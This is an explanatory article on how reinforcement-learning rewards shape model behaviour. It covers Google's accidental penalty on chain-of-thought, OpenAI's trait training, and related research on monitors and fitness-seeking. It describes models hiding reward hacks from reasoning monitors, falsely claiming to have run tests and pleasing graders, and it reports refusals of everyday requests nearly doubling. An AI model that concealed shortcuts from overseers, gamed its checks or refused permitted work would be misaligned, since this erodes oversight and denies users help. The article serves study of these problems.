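Google's case began with an attempt to discourage bad behaviour. Models trained by reinforcement learning often find shortcuts, called reward hacks, that earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it took a shortcut and why.

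*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and was not part of any production model. Google later analysed it to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning.

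Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is easy to misread as the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

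| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words must have declined for other reasons as well. The model may have used fewer or milder words for each shortcut, or stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected. Either way, a monitor that searched for these words would have reported a large improvement even though the behaviour probably got worse.

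### Penalizing an act and penalizing its description

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, while a shortcut earns the reward of 1 point 90% of the time. A grader subtracts 0.6 points whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects 20% of shortcuts from the solution alone, and all of those that the model mentions if it can also read the reasoning. The average rewards are:

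| Rollout | Grader reads only the solution | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When the grader reads only the solution, this penalty fails because shortcuts still earn more reward than honest attempts. But mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward, and people can still find out about it there. When the grader also reads the reasoning, a shortcut mentioned there earns less than an honest attempt, while an unmentioned one still earns the most. Training then favours rollouts that leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, even if they do so by chance and not as part of a plan to deceive anyone.

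The second penalty can seem to work if a developer checks only the early steps. If 11% of shortcuts are silent, shortcuts earn 0.35 on average, less than honest attempts, so they become rarer. Once more than about 21% are silent, shortcuts earn more than 0.40 on average and become more common again.

To discourage the shortcuts themselves, the grader has to recognize them from the solution. In this example, it would need to catch more than 83% of them, or the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points at the current detection rate. A penalty that large would sharply reduce the reward for any honest answer the grader wrongly flagged.

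Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The cause of the rise in shortcuts is less certain, because a model may get better at exploiting an imperfect reward during any long run.

Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the broader rule that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to inspect how the model reached it. Under this rule, developers have to leave a visible problem in place until they can detect it some other way. The rule still seems right when the alternative is a penalty that mainly hides the evidence.

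Following the rule takes some care in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes another company for making the same kind of mistake more than once ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). The risk may also vary between models. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control could presumably learn to omit a shortcut more easily, but the test doesn't measure whether it would.

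### A diluted term and a misdirected one

The two failures need different fixes. According to OpenAI, new signals weakened the influence of a useful one in GPT-4o's case, so restoring that influence or reducing the weight on user feedback should help. In Google's case, the penalty targeted the wrong text, and a larger weight could make the problem worse. If the penalty in the example doubles to 1.2 points, an open shortcut earns −0.30 and a silent one earns 0.66. The gain from staying silent rises from 0.48 to 0.96 points, and a silent shortcut still earns more than an honest attempt.

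A developer could also repeat Google's mistake while trying to fix OpenAI's. Suppose the developer penalizes flattery using a classifier that detects compliments. The model could stop calling a bad plan brilliant but still advise the user to go ahead with it, which would make the sycophancy harder to notice. A better reward term would compare the model's advice with the advice it gives when the user expresses the opposite opinion, although a model could satisfy that test by being vague. A sycophancy measure is also more useful for deciding on a release if it has not been part of the reward, as OpenAI's A/B test illustrates.

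The cases also differ in how much harm they did and how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's update reached ChatGPT's users, and the company withdrew it within days, but its explanation is a judgement made soon afterwards. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports measuring sycophancy before and after the update, or a training run without the thumbs signal. Google's small run has before-and-after figures and a comparison, but doesn't show that any released Gemini model hides its shortcuts.

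Neither company has published its full reward or the weights. Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI's primary signal measured, how much influence it lost, or whether user feedback mattered more than the other changes. They also can't rerun Google's training or check its counts of silent shortcuts, which are hard to identify because the model never mentions them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. A method like this might separate the effect of the thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update from that of the other changes, but it would probably need the scores of individual rollouts, which only OpenAI has.

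## Training for beneficial traits alongside ordinary tasks

GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI's own description of good behaviour discouraged it, and no developer can write a reward term for every such side effect. One response is to reward good habits in general and hope they carry over to situations nobody has scored. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Their model did better than one with only ordinary training on 44 of 53 outside tests, which covered subjects such as honesty, safety and health advice.

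They had some reason to expect this. Models that learn one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can deceive people or give harmful advice in unrelated settings, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Good habits might spread in the same way. The researchers also compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found that a model's rank on one test weakly predicted its rank on another, so the tests have a little in common. The average correlation was 0.107, while shuffled scores would almost always give less than 0.03.

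### Fifteen traits in twelve settings

A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one of fifteen traits and one of twelve settings, which ranged from medicine and law to games and music. The researchers steered it towards hard cases, with conflicting interests, pressure from the user or uncertain facts, so that neither bland help nor a refusal would be a good answer. A truthfulness scenario in medicine might require correcting an unsupported claim, and one in science might require distinguishing measured results from assumed ones.

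Each conversation had its own criteria, which described what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. The paper doesn't give the formula that turned these criteria into a reward, or identify the grader. The researchers tested seven of the traits on new scenarios:

| Trait | What a good answer does | Ordinary training | With trait data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Makes the strongest claim the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
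| Metacognitive transparency | Shows its assumptions, doubts and self-corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | Accepts correction or shutdown and preserves oversight | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | Identifies hazards early and prefers reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protects the weaker party's safety and agency | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Relies on open criteria instead of prestige or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
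| Universalizable fairness | Applies standards that would look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

Some of the other eight traits involve being useful, such as fitting practical advice into a short answer. Rewarding them gives the model an incentive not to respond cautiously to every problem.

The fairness trait resembles the swap test for counterfactual fairness, but a grader that scores one answer at a time, like Deng and Ji's classifier, can't compare how the model treats different people. None of the outside tests the paper names measures a gap between groups, so we can't tell from the higher fairness score whether the model treats groups of users more equally.

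Each prompt had its own kind of reward, so nobody had to decide how much truthfulness should count relative to correct code in a single reward. Each kind of prompt was instead weighted by its share of the training mix, as in Pan and colleagues' mix of bias questions and mathematics. If the fifteen traits had equal shares, about one prompt in 300 trained fairness.

### Gains outside the trained scenarios

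On the 53 outside tests, the model with trait data scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. After a correction for the number of tests, it scored significantly higher on 30 tests and significantly lower on 3.

Sixteen of the tests used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic instead of invented prompts. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Its average gain on the other 37 tests must have been about 11.5 points. Real prompts may have left less room for improvement. The model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test, which Jagadeesh and colleagues say they can't rule out.

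Two further runs tested how far the traits carry over. In the first, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. In the second, the 5% contained no health or science conversations, and the model still gave better health advice, including on tests with marking criteria written by doctors. Jagadeesh and colleagues write in a blog post that the health-only result initially surprised them.

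The most informative run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly in that run, compared with seven under the trait reward, so the conversations alone don't explain the gains. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs. However, three separate runs with trait rewards improved and the run without them did not, so luck in one run is an unlikely explanation.

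One of the largest gains, in avoiding reward hacks, is uncertain because two tests gave different results. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the health-only model's score for avoiding hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score of the model trained on all the settings rose from 0.145 to 0.364 on tasks that neither it nor the comparison model refused. But in a separate test of how well a monitor can detect such hacks, the model trained on all the settings and the comparison model misbehaved about equally often, in 47% to 50% of cases. The two tests may define a hack differently.

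### Capability and refusals

Replacing 5% of the ordinary training did not lower any of the four ability scores:

| Test | Ordinary training | With trait data |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software were statistically significant. Even a 5% share of bias questions had lowered Pan and colleagues' mathematics scores, so the lack of a loss in performance here is encouraging. It is odd, though, that a software score rose by 7 points when conversations about honesty were added to training. Perhaps the model spent less of its ordinary training learning to cheat, or perhaps chance differences between runs did affect this result.

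The clearer drawback was that the model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Safe-completion training had rewarded indirect help in order to reduce bare refusals. Here the largest increase was on a test of emotional reliance, where refusals rose from 7% to 40% while the score rose to a perfect 1.000. If every answer got full marks, including the refusals, the score doesn't show whether a lonely user got any help.

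To check whether refusals explained the improvements, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused. Scores rose on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 are the trait tests in the table above, and the model had trained on similar scenarios. Without those seven, the average gain is 0.061. The score for scheming improved by only 0.002, and the score for deception in the model's reasoning worsened by 0.003. Removing refusals also removes cases where refusing was the right answer, so these figures may understate the improvement. Even so, the remaining gain is smaller than the headline figure and is concentrated in areas such as medical questions, mental health and reward hacking.

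The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When the researchers told the models to play a careless medical adviser, the average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 after ordinary training, but only from 0.455 to 0.336 after trait training. Telling the models to play a careful adviser helped both about equally.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. This comparison is much weaker, because the other model had received no reinforcement training. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement training might have given it the same resistance.

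### An open replication

OpenAI has not released the conversations or the training environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and published their code, data and trained models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps of GRPO, adjusting a small set of added parameters. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so the full run used 51,200 rollouts. For ordinary training, they used a mix of open tasks with checkable answers, including medical exam questions.

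Trait training raised this model's trait scores in settings left out of training, improved its results on alignment benchmarks, and made it more resistant to prompts telling it to play a harmful character. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't depend on a secret dataset or a very large model.

The results on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suggest two main reasons. Their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and newer models may have had less room to improve.

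These explanations have different implications. If newer models already behave well in the scenarios, there is little left to teach them, and a weak result is mostly harmless. If the conversations were too poor, the method will need better scenarios and graders with every generation of models, and a developer's best model may have nothing better to learn from. Scoring the two models on harder scenarios before training would help show which explanation is right. OpenAI's measurements offer some support for the first, since trait scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without this intervention.

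### Tracing a trait back to the reward

Comparing whole training runs shows that a reward changed a trait, but using such comparisons to find which part of the reward was responsible takes a lot of compute. Apollo Research and its co-authors propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They argue that most discussion of these pressures is still qualitative, and that measurements would let people test their arguments against one another. They verified the framework across several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The aim is to help developers find and remove the cause of a bad trait instead of treating the symptom.

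The covariance law already allows a rough accounting of this kind. For a trait that each rollout either has or lacks, it becomes

change in frequency ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

where p is the trait's current frequency and η is the step size. If the score is a weighted sum, the difference in brackets splits into one part for each reward term. Suppose that 10% of a coding model's rollouts claim to have run a test that the model never ran:

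| Reward term | Weight | Average with the false claim | Average without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program works | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Judge's rating of the explanation | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | | +0.05 |

No term in the reward measures false claims, but the judge's rating makes them more common. Halving the rating's weight would stop the increase. Someone still has to find the false claims, perhaps with a classifier. Because the classifier is not part of the reward, training gives the model no incentive to fool it, whereas the penalty in Google's accidental run did.

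The factor p(1 − p) makes a rare trait slow to appear. If η times the difference in score stays at 0.05, the trait needs about 48 steps to go from 1% of rollouts to 10%, and another 44 to reach 50%. The difference in score exists from the start, so a developer could in principle measure it early and predict the growth. In practice, at 1%, a batch of 512 rollouts would contain only about five with the trait, so the estimate would be very noisy.

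Like the covariance law, this arithmetic leaves out how training on one prompt changes responses to others through shared parameters. Those changes must have produced the gains in OpenAI's health-only run.

### Learning the value or pleasing the grader

A model can meet a truthfulness criterion by being truthful or by working out what a truthfulness grader scores highly. Both approaches produce the same answer on most prompts, so the reward can't distinguish them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and gives current examples such as models that hardcode the answers to test cases or downplay problems in their work.

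Training on many traits and settings may strengthen either motive, holding the values or pleasing the grader. When fifteen traits are rewarded in twelve settings, a model gains less from a trick that works only in medicine, which is an argument for rewarding values broadly. But pleasing the grader works in all twelve settings. *Physics of RL* studies a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reasoning about the reward more likely to take over. With enough diversity, such reasoning dominates even if it starts out very rare. For each tenfold fall in its starting probability, diversity must rise by a roughly constant factor to compensate. It is not known whether real models follow this pattern.

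The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. They run it on versions saved at different points in training to see whose preferences the model comes to favour. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not reproduce the shift towards the grader's preferences. However, Olmo was trained on checkable answers, and a model can probably please a grader of values more easily without doing the right thing.

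OpenAI's results give some reasons to think that the model learned more than how to please graders. Training with a reward for helpfulness should also have strengthened a general habit of pleasing graders, but that run brought no significant gains. The trait-trained model's reasoning was also no harder to monitor. On a test of scheming, misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, while the monitorability score rose from 0.740 to 0.907. That score multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears, so if the two shares were equal, each rose from about 86% to 95%. The model could still have learned what value graders in particular reward, especially if the graders used in training and testing share blind spots.

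Graders of behaviour can go wrong in this way. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to question other models and uncover hidden faults. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include target models without hidden faults, or the auditors would have raised too many false alarms.

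Trait training may need a similar correction. The generator was meant to produce difficult dilemmas, so a model could learn to treat every request as one. Refusals of everyday requests nearly doubled, which would fit this explanation. A natural next experiment would be to add ordinary conversations to the trait data, with criteria that penalize needless caution.

A stricter grader might not be enough. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor whose verdicts enter the reward can become unable to detect hacks later in training. Their method directs what the model learns from a detected hack into a separate set of parameters, instead of penalizing the hack. They delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even hacks that the monitors had missed. The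 method may be harder to apply to values such as fairness, where the fault is often something missing from an answer.

The resistance to later changes that OpenAI measured is an advantage only if the model has learned the right traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues present their traits as a starting point, not a settled list of values, and warn against locking undesirable traits into a model. Rewarding corrigibility along with the other traits is a partial safeguard, since a corrigible model should accept correction of anything else it has learned wrongly. However, corrigibility still had one of the two lowest scores among the seven traits after training.
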